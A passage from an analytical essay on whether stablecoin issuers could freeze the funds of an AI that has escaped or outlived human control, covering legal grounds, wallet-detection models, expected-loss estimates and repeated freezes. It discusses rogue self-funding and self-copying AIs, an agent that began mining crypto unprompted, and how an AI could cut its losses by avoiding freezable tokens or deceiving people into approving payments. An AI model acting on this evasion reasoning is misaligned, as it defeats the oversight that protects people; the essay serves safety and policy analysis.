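The attackers made about 32,000 transactions on Tron, at up to 1,300 an hour. Tether's slowest freeze on Tron took 44 minutes, in which the attackers could have made about 950 transactions at their peak rate. An ordinary program is therefore already much faster than an issuer, and replacing it with an AI would add little speed. But an AI might react better, for example by noticing the first freeze and changing its plans at once, while a human thief was still working out what had happened. In both cases, the best response is to freeze the money while most of it is still at a few addresses.

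### An AI that has earned its money

Suppose an AI runs on rented computers, sells translations for USDC, and pays its own bills. It may have slipped out of its developer's control, or its owner may have died without switching it off. No person can give it instructions, and it hasn't stolen anything.

Somebody has to notice the AI before its tokens can be frozen, and its customers have no reason to complain. The most likely people to notice are its former operators, who may find signs that a copy of their model is running somewhere else, and the company that rents it computers. Either might also be able to link the AI to an address. The computer company knows which address pays the bills, and every customer knows an address that the AI has used to collect money. Investigators can then follow payments on the ledger to look for the AI's other addresses.

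If the AI didn't know that anyone was looking for it, investigators would have more time than they do after a theft. They could take weeks to list its addresses on every blockchain and go to a judge. The issuers could then freeze all the addresses at about the same time, which matters because the first freeze would warn the AI that the rest of its money was at risk.

#### Is control by an AI a ground for a freeze?

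Finding a ground for freezing the tokens would be harder. None of the grounds EMM Legal lists for Tether, and neither of the two exceptions in Circle's access denial policy, depends on whether an AI controls the address. Circle also sells wallets for AI agents, so it could hardly treat every address run by an AI as suspicious.

Tether has enough discretion to freeze the tokens anyway. If police in a country it works with asked for a freeze and explained that the AI was out of control, Tether might well agree. Circle could argue that the AI threatened the security or integrity of its stablecoin network, but an AI selling translations for USDC uses the network as Circle intended, so Circle would more likely wait for an order.

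The GENIUS Act's definition of a lawful order doesn't exclude tokens held by an AI, but a judge would still need some other law on which to base the order. There are several possibilities:

- **Fraud.** The AI may have pretended to be a person to rent computers or find customers.
- **Theft of the model.** If someone copied the model without permission, its developer could argue that the earnings come from stolen property.
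- **Sanctions.** The US Treasury could list the AI's addresses if a sanctioned group controlled or benefited from it. It is less clear whether the Treasury could list an AI with no person or organisation behind it.
- **Ownership.** If the law doesn't allow an AI to own property, the tokens presumably belong to someone else, such as its former operator, who could ask a court to protect them.

Ownership looks like the most useful ground for a freeze because it doesn't require a crime. Courts have ordered Circle to freeze USDC while private parties argued over who owned it, as in the dispute that trapped Zama's pool. But the former operator may not want to come forward, because a company that claims the AI's earnings will find it harder to deny responsibility for what the AI did to get them. The damages could be much larger than the balance at the address.

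A legislature could solve this by making the absence of a responsible person a ground for a temporary freeze. That would be better than making AI control a ground, which would also cover Ana's agent and every other agent that makes honest payments. Circle's terms already bar an agent from using its platform until a person has accepted responsibility for it, and a law could extend this idea to agents outside the platform. The main difficulty is that people who hold their own keys haven't registered as responsible for their addresses either, so an issuer would need some evidence that an address belonged to an ownerless AI before freezing it.

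### How software flags a suspect wallet

Tracing software follows payments outward from known crimes. It works well for stolen tokens but not for tokens an AI earned honestly, because those don't lead back to a crime.

Machine-learning programs can also be trained on already labelled wallets to find the patterns of behaviour that distinguish criminal ones. Juvinski and colleagues built a dataset called StableAML to test this on USDT and USDC. They collected nearly 335 million transfers made on Ethereum between November 2017 and August 2025, involving about 55 million addresses. The labels came from security companies, sanctions lists and the issuers' own blacklists.

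The team described each wallet with 68 features. Some record whether the wallet deals with exchanges, lending programs or trading programs. Others count large transfers, repeated payments of the same amount, and connections to suspicious wallets two or three payments away. The team selected 16,433 wallets in three groups: normal (48.7%), cybercrime (36.5%), and blocklisted (14.8%), which means sanctioned by a government or frozen by an issuer. They trained several kinds of model on 80% of the wallets and tested the models on the other 3,287.

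The best model was CatBoost, which combines many decision trees. Each tree sorts wallets by asking a series of simple questions, such as whether a wallet has made more than five transfers above $10,000. Its results on the test wallets were:

| Group | Wallets given this label that belonged to the group | Wallets in the group that the model found |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 99.3% | 100% |
| Cybercrime | 98.7% | 98.3% |
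| Blocklisted | 95.8% | 94.4% |

Blocklisted wallets were the hardest to recognise because issuers and governments block addresses for many reasons. Logistic regression, a simpler model, found only 49% of them. Models that learn from the network of payments also did worse than CatBoost, partly because the data can't be used to follow funds after someone exchanges USDT or USDC for another asset.

CatBoost relied mostly on behaviour other than a wallet's dealings with known criminals. When Juvinski and colleagues removed the features that measured such dealings, the model's overall score, an average across the three groups on a scale from 0 to 1, fell only from 0.978 to 0.968.

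#### Why real error rates would be higher

The test was much easier than an issuer's job. The team removed normal wallets that were within two or three payments of a known criminal, to avoid undetected accomplices. That's a reasonable way to get clean training data, but it also removes people like Ana, who sold a car to a dealer paid by a scammer. The published error rates therefore don't cover the innocent holders who most resemble criminals. Juvinski and colleagues acknowledge that their filter makes the groups easier to separate than they would be in practice.

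The features also cover each wallet's whole history up to August 2025, including any time after a freeze. A frozen wallet can't send the frozen token, so the model may have partly learned to recognise the effects of freezes. That wouldn't help an issuer decide what to freeze next.

The study's account of its errors is slightly inconsistent. In the results, CatBoost classifies every normal wallet in the test correctly, but the error analysis describes nine arbitrage bots (programs that profit from price differences between markets) that it wrongly flagged. Nine errors among roughly 1,600 normal wallets would be a false alarm rate of about 0.6%.

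Even that low rate would be a problem for automatic freezes, because nearly all wallets are innocent. About 0.7% of the addresses in the team's data were malicious or suspicious. At that proportion, a million addresses would include about 6,600 such addresses. If the model caught nearly all of them and wrongly flagged 0.6% of the rest, it would also flag about 6,000 innocent addresses. Nearly half of the flagged addresses would be innocent, even if the model worked as well in practice as in the test.

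This would still be much better than the rule-based systems common in traditional finance, for which Juvinski and colleagues cite false positive rates above 95%. It makes the software useful for choosing which wallets a person should examine first, which is how the team recommends using it. They warn that a high risk score doesn't establish money laundering in the legal sense.

### Telling an AI from a person

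StableAML has no category for AI, and its results suggest that adding one would be difficult. The ledger can show that a wallet makes payments at three in the morning, in identical amounts, or faster than anyone could type. Those patterns are evidence of automation, but they don't by themselves distinguish an AI from the arbitrage bots in the study. An AI that decided on each payment separately might even look less automated than a person who had set up a monthly transfer.

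Someone could train a model on wallets known to belong to agents, such as those on Circle's platform. But those agents have owners and spending limits, so their behavior may be a poor guide to that of an AI with neither. A more basic problem is that blockchain analysis can follow assets but can't directly identify who controls a wallet, according to Elliptic, as reported by Radar Digital. The best evidence that an AI controls an address would come from records outside the blockchain, such as computer rental bills, the developer's logs, or the AI's messages to customers.

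For now, issuers are more likely to mistake honest agents for criminals. One sign of laundering that StableAML measures is repeated payments of the same amount, which an agent makes when it buys the same service a hundred times a day. Software trained on data from before agents were common could flag many of them. If Tether froze Ana's address for this reason, she would have to show what her agent had bought and why. She should keep her agent's purchase records, because the ledger shows only amounts and addresses.

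After a theft, the issuer can justify a freeze by identifying the victim and tracing the money, whether the thief is an AI or a person. Investigating who controls the address first would only give the thief more time. Whether an AI controls the address also matters little for Ana's agent, since she is responsible for its payments. It does matter for an AI that has earned its money and has no owner, because the lack of a responsible person may be the only reason to freeze its tokens.

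A court could deal with this uncertainty without deciding whether the holder was an AI. If investigators had good evidence from outside the ledger, a judge could order a short freeze and send a notice to the address, asking for a responsible person to come forward. A person mistaken for an AI could answer through a lawyer and get the tokens back, though people with strong reasons for secrecy might be afraid to. Someone might also falsely claim to be the owner on the AI's behalf. Courts already face similar claims, such as Riverstone's lawsuit for an unnamed client, and a judge can demand evidence of where the money came from. Anyone who made such a claim would also be taking responsibility for the AI, so a court would at least have someone it could order to stop it.

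## How much a freeze would take from an AI

Since Tether and Circle can block any address, they might seem to hold a kill switch over every AI that keeps its money in dollar tokens. That follows only if five premises are true:

1. Much of the AI's wealth is in tokens that an issuer can freeze.
2. Investigators know the addresses where it keeps them.
3. The issuer agrees to act.
4. The tokens are still there when the freeze takes effect.
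5. Losing them limits what the AI can do.

Premises 1 to 4 determine how much money the AI loses. If any of them does not hold at all, the AI loses nothing. Whether the loss would stop the AI is a separate question.

### An expected loss of $25 million

Multiplying the AI's wealth by a number for each of the first four premises gives a rough estimate of the damage:

expected loss = wealth × freezable share × chance that investigators know the addresses × chance that the issuer acts × part not yet moved

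Suppose an AI has $100 million, 80% of it in USDT and USDC. Suppose also that there is a 50% chance that investigators know its addresses. If they do, there is a 90% chance that the issuers freeze those addresses, and 70% of the tokens are still there when the issuers do so.

$100 million × 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.7 = $25.2 million

All of these inputs are illustrative, and an AI with $100 million would be an unusually large target. Bitquery counted 11,085 freezes by Tether on Ethereum and Tron. The frozen tokens were worth $5.85 billion when the freezes took effect, an average of about $530,000 per freeze.

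The $25.2 million is an average over many possible outcomes. If investigators find either all of the AI's addresses or none of them, the AI has a 45% chance of losing $56 million and otherwise loses nothing. If they are certain to find half of its tokens, it has a 90% chance of losing $28 million. The expected loss is the same, but the AI could be left with as little as $44 million in the first case and $72 million in the second.

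Changing one input at a time shows which of them matter most here:

| Input | Original value | Expected loss with a lower value | Expected loss if raised to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freezable share | 0.8 | $6.3 million (at 0.2) | $31.5 million |
| Investigators know the addresses | 0.5 | $5.0 million (at 0.1) | $50.4 million |
| Issuer acts | 0.9 | $8.4 million (at 0.3) | $28.0 million |
| Part not yet moved | 0.7 | $10.8 million (at 0.3) | $36.0 million |

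Better investigation could double the expected loss, because its input, 0.5, is the smallest and has the most room to rise. A perfectly cooperative issuer would add less than $3 million. If the issuer were reluctant, the ranking of these two improvements would be different.

The inputs also affect each other. If the AI stole its money, the victim can point investigators to the right address and the issuer has a clear reason to freeze it, but the AI has reason to move the tokens at once. Values of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.4 for the last three inputs give an expected loss of $25.9 million. An AI that quietly earned the same sum might have values of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.95, which give an expected loss of $4.6 million, even though nearly all its tokens remain where they were.

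### Which inputs have evidence behind them

By Circle's count, agents that pay openly through x402 use almost only USDC, so a freezable share of 0.8 may be too low for them. It would be far too high for a thief like the Bybit hacker, who got almost only ether. In the Binance theft, issuers stopped about 42% of the money and could have stopped slightly more than half.

The share may rise, because the new US and Hong Kong laws require licensed issuers to be able to freeze their tokens. Some blockchains can also freeze funds themselves. Elem and Talmon cite a scan of 166 blockchains, which found that 16 had working freeze functions and another 19 could add one with fairly small changes.

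Nothing supports the 0.5 for knowing the addresses. Estimating it would require a list of AIs that had kept money without an owner's knowledge, including those nobody found.

A 0.9 chance that the issuer acts seems reasonable for Tether when the police ask, but not for Circle, whose record in early 2026 CryptoSlate summed up as "slow on theft, sweeping on civil process". The chance that Circle acts is close to 1 with a court order and has usually been close to 0 without one, so an average of the two would be misleading.

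Two sets of figures on how much is left when a freeze takes effect both suggest that 0.7 is optimistic. BlockSec counts 54% of blacklisted addresses as mostly emptied, meaning they had sent out at least 90% of everything they had ever received. Even if the rest had kept every token, the average address would have held at most 51% of what it had received. But a shop that sells its USDT every evening would also pass the 90% mark within a few weeks, so many of these addresses may have been spending normally.

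Elem and Talmon studied 52 emergency interventions on blockchains. A fixed group of key holders, the arrangement Tether uses, carried out 38 of them. These groups typically contained an incident in about 30 minutes, and Elem and Talmon put their containment success rate at 38%. If the groups saved roughly that share of the money, using 0.38 instead of 0.7 lowers the AI's expected loss to $13.7 million. Committees took two to three times as long but had a success rate of 54%, probably because they dealt with different kinds of incidents. Many of the 52 cases were attacks on trading or lending programs, so they are only a rough guide to a freeze of dollar tokens.

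### Losing money and shutting down

Losing $56 million would reduce what the AI could do next, because an AI with money can rent more computers and pay people to do things for it. *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts Creates New Vectors* (Marino and Juels, 2025) argues that acquiring crypto is nearly the same as acquiring resources, because it can buy so many goods and services. AI developers already test for the ability to acquire resources as a dangerous capability, and some tests of whether a model could copy itself include setting up a Bitcoin wallet.

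It wouldn't switch off a single computer. Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Sovereign Agent*, examine AI systems that could pay for their own operation without human help. They point out that shutting down the machine on which such an agent runs can disable it however much money it has. A freeze has the opposite limitation, since it takes the money and leaves the machine running, at least until the next bill. In their model, an agent can support itself if its expected income, E[R], covers its costs over some period:

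E[R] ≥ cost of running the model + tools + rented computers and storage + transaction fees + failed attempts

This condition doesn't depend on the agent's savings. The agent can keep operating with an empty account if its customers pay before its bills arrive, in money it can still spend.

An AI can cost little to run. Qu and colleagues cite a cost of about one dollar an hour for MiniMax M2.5, a model released in 2026, in some configurations. They also cite an agent that wrote and published more than 2,000 blog posts and earned about $200 in a week. A week at a dollar an hour costs $168, but these were two different systems, so the comparison shows only that breaking even is plausible. At the same price, the $44 million left after the larger freeze would run about 5,000 copies of the AI for a year. The leading models cost more to run, but even a few hundred copies would be a serious problem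 if nobody controlled them.

Some agents would stop running if they lost their money. Bankless, a crypto publication, describes Automaton, an open-source template for agents that buy their own computing power. An Automaton regularly checks its wallet, spends less when the balance is low, and stops when it reaches zero. A freeze could therefore stop an Automaton that had no other funds. But a frozen address still shows its full balance, so the software might not cut its spending until a payment failed.

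Most agents have an operator who can stop them by shutting down the model or the servers, which is simpler than having their tokens frozen. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, a 2026 survey, criticises projects that advertise a wallet as what makes an agent autonomous. A wallet lets the agent pay without asking someone each time, but the operator can still shut the agent down. There is therefore little reason to involve Tether or Circle unless the agent has already sent the money to somebody else.

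A freeze is more useful if nobody knows where the AI is running, but even then it is only one of several measures. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) proposes tracing a rogue AI to its hardware and shutting it down. It also suggests strict identity checks at cloud companies, online financial services and freelance platforms to keep such an AI from gathering resources. Unlike a freeze, checks at a freelance platform could cut off the AI's income.

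### Repeated freezes against a steady income

Suppose the AI with $100 million earns $6 million more than it spends each quarter, and investigators target it every quarter. If the original inputs stay the same, each round takes an average of 25.2% of its wealth.

| Quarter | Wealth before the freeze | Average amount frozen | Wealth afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $100.0 million | $25.2 million | $74.8 million |
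| 2 | $80.8 million | $20.4 million | $60.4 million |
| 3 | $66.4 million | $16.7 million | $49.7 million |
| 4 | $55.7 million | $14.0 million | $41.7 million |
| Long run | $23.8 million | $6.0 million | $17.8 million |

The AI loses more than half of its wealth in the first year, but its wealth doesn't fall to zero. It levels off at about $23.8 million, where each freeze takes as much as the AI has earned since the last one. That level is the AI's net income between freezes ($6 million) divided by the share of its wealth that each freeze takes (25.2%).

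How often investigators act makes a large difference. If they acted only once a year, the AI would earn $24 million between freezes, and its wealth before each freeze would settle at about $95 million, so yearly freezes would hardly shrink its wealth.

An AI that spends more than it earns is much easier to stop. If its deficit is $2 million a month, $100 million lasts 50 months. After a single freeze of $56 million, the remaining $44 million lasts 22 months.

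North Korea is the best real example of a holder whose income keeps pace with freezes. *Superintelligence Strategy*, a 2025 paper, warns that an AI beyond human control could finance itself the same way, by repeatedly stealing crypto. According to Novaknown, TRM attributes about $12.8 billion of crypto theft since 2017 to North Korea, $7.4 billion of it in 2026. TRM counted $2.7 billion as frozen on the night of the Binance theft, the largest freeze on record. Subtracting that leaves $4.7 billion for 2026, which is still North Korea's best year and not far below the $5.4 billion it took in all the earlier years together.

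Iran has also lost tokens more than once, in April and July 2026. BlockSec puts all Iran-linked seizures at roughly $1 billion since the enforcement campaign Operation Economic Fury began. The April freeze did not exhaust Iran's supply. The tokens lost in July might have been new income or money that investigators had missed in April.

Honest work now looks like a realistic source of income for an AI, though it may be less steady than theft is for a state. In April 2026, Qu and colleagues cited the Remote Labor Index, a test built from real freelance projects, in which the best agent had done acceptable work on 2.5% of the projects. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*. An agent would also have to find clients and keep its costs below its fees, neither of which the index measures.

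Some income doesn't require customers. Marino and Juels mention an agent that researchers at Alibaba were developing, which began to mine cryptocurrency without anyone telling it to. Mining means earning new coins by doing computations for a blockchain. The agent was using its host's computers, so switching it off would have ended the income, but freezing dollar tokens would not have affected that income.

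### The cost of avoiding dollar tokens

In the examples so far, the AI keeps the same share of its wealth in freezable tokens whatever happens, but a holder that expects a freeze has reason to keep less in them. With the original inputs, each dollar in USDT or USDC carries an expected loss of 31.5 cents (0.5 × 0.9 × 0.7). A holder that cared only about money would avoid these tokens if avoiding them cost less than 31.5 cents per dollar.

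One drawback of holding bitcoin or ether is that their prices can change a great deal within a year, while computing companies mostly set their prices in dollars. If the AI set aside $10 million of bitcoin for a year's bills and the price fell by 30%, it would be $3 million short. The price might rise instead, but an unexpected profit would help the AI less than a missed payment would hurt it if the missed payment shut down its computers.

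Also, fewer sellers accept the alternatives. If nearly all x402 payments are in USDC, an AI that refused to hold USDC would have little use for x402. It would have to choose from fewer suppliers and might pay more.

The Binance attacker paid this kind of cost all at once, losing about 12% when exchanging USDT for ether, according to Chainalysis figures that Novaknown reports. Most of that loss came from trading in a hurry. The trade was good for a thief who expected a freeze within the hour, but it would have been bad for a holder who saw a 5% chance of one.

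Suppose our AI also pays 12% to reduce its freezable share from 80% to 20%. Moving $60 million costs it $7.2 million, and the expected loss on the remaining $20 million is $6.3 million. Its total expected cost falls from $25.2 million to $13.5 million. The power to freeze still costs the AI a substantial sum, but much of that goes to traders, and investigators can now get only $20 million frozen.

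*Assessing the Impact of Sanctions in the Crypto Ecosystem*, a 2024 study, offers some evidence of how holders react when they know a government is targeting them. It followed the bitcoin addresses of sanctioned groups and businesses. Some kept making payments after the sanctions, and most left at least a small balance in place. The two with the largest balances, 50 bitcoin or more, moved their money out. These are only two cases, and nobody could have frozen the bitcoin. But it makes sense that the holders with the most to lose would react the most, and an AI with $100 million would be one of them.

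Honest holders face the same choice. PYMNTS's *Token Freezes Force CFOs to Rethink Stablecoin Risk* warns finance chiefs that an issuer could freeze a company's tokens because of where they had been before the company received them. In a PYMNTS survey, 13% of mid-sized firms used stablecoins. The survey doesn't show that fear of freezes keeps the others away, but a company that has to check the history of every incoming payment loses some of the convenience it wanted from a stablecoin.

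### Freezes as a safeguard

One advantage of freezing an AI's tokens is that nobody has to find its computers first. A freeze also avoids shutting down a data centre, which would interrupt every other customer there. A mistaken freeze is bad for whoever owns the tokens, but the issuer can lift it the same day.

Qu and colleagues argue that when an agent has no owner a court can reach, the court needs something against which to enforce an injunction or a fine. They consider giving such agents a limited legal status, like a company's, but worry that people would use it to escape blame for what their agents did. They therefore propose attaching legal duties to the agent's funds and allowing the funds to be frozen or seized. Anyone who materially helped to deploy the agent or benefited from it would remain liable.

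Marino and Juels suggest a milder use of the selective freezes that some stablecoins already allow. Platforms could require evidence of human approval for transactions that look abnormal. A person who had made the payment could provide it within minutes, but an AI without an owner would have to persuade or deceive someone into providing it. Marino and Juels recommend research on how an AI might try to do this.

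A freeze could also help other measures succeed. In Qu and colleagues' model, a self-copying AI persists if it starts new copies faster than defenders remove them. Suppose it has 100 copies, starts 12 more a day, and loses 10 a day to shutdowns, so it grows by two a day. If a freeze halves its budget for renting computers, it can start only six a day. The freeze doesn't shut down any copies itself, but the total now falls by four a day, and the last copy disappears after 25 days.

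This safeguard adds little to the harm that holders already bear. Elem and Talmon's model of emergency powers includes three kinds of harm: the damage done before anyone intervenes, the disruption that the intervention causes, and a loss of trust that persists even if there is never an emergency. Holders of USDT and USDC already bear the loss of trust, because the issuers can freeze tokens in response to theft and sanctions. Elem and Talmon also found that fewer than 50 incidents caused about 80% of the losses they studied. A power like this is therefore useful mainly in rare and very large cases, and a rogue AI with $100 million would be one.

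The arguments against relying on freezes are stronger when the AI is capable. Marino and Juels write that stablecoins "remain a popular vehicle for money-laundering", which suggests to them that issuers' controls are limited. This shows that freezes don't end laundering, but we can't tell from it how much laundering there would be without them. Juvinski and colleagues, citing Griffin's team, hold that freezes have made illicit payments substantially more expensive and easier to trace.

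Despite their proposal, Qu and colleagues doubt that control by cloud companies, platforms or governments can rule out self-funding agents. They argue that such control "affects prevalence, not existence", partly because an agent with a crypto wallet depends less on any single institution. That is true of an agent that has accepted the drawbacks of holding something other than USDC, but a wallet full of USDC depends entirely on Circle.

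An AI that prepares for a freeze could also have a much smaller expected loss. All the evidence on freezes comes from human holders, many of whom were careless or in a hurry. If a more careful AI halved each of the four inputs, the expected loss would fall to a sixteenth, from $25.2 million to about $1.6 million. Freezes would then work best against careless AIs, which are also the easiest to stop by other means. Giving issuers wider powers to compensate would let anyone who misused those powers do more harm to everyone else.

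Developers and owners might also become careless if they assume that an issuer can always take the money back. A spending limit works before a payment, so nobody has to find an address or persuade an issuer. An owner who raises an agent's limit from 50 to 50,000 USDC a day because Circle could freeze the money is replacing a reliable control with one that recovers about a quarter of the loss, given the inputs used here.

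A developer could test the weakest of those inputs fairly cheaply by giving a supervised agent a modest sum in USDC, letting it earn and spend for a month, and challenging a tracing company to find its addresses without help. Twenty such trials wouldn't establish what a hostile AI could do, but they would provide a measured value to use in place of the 0.5.
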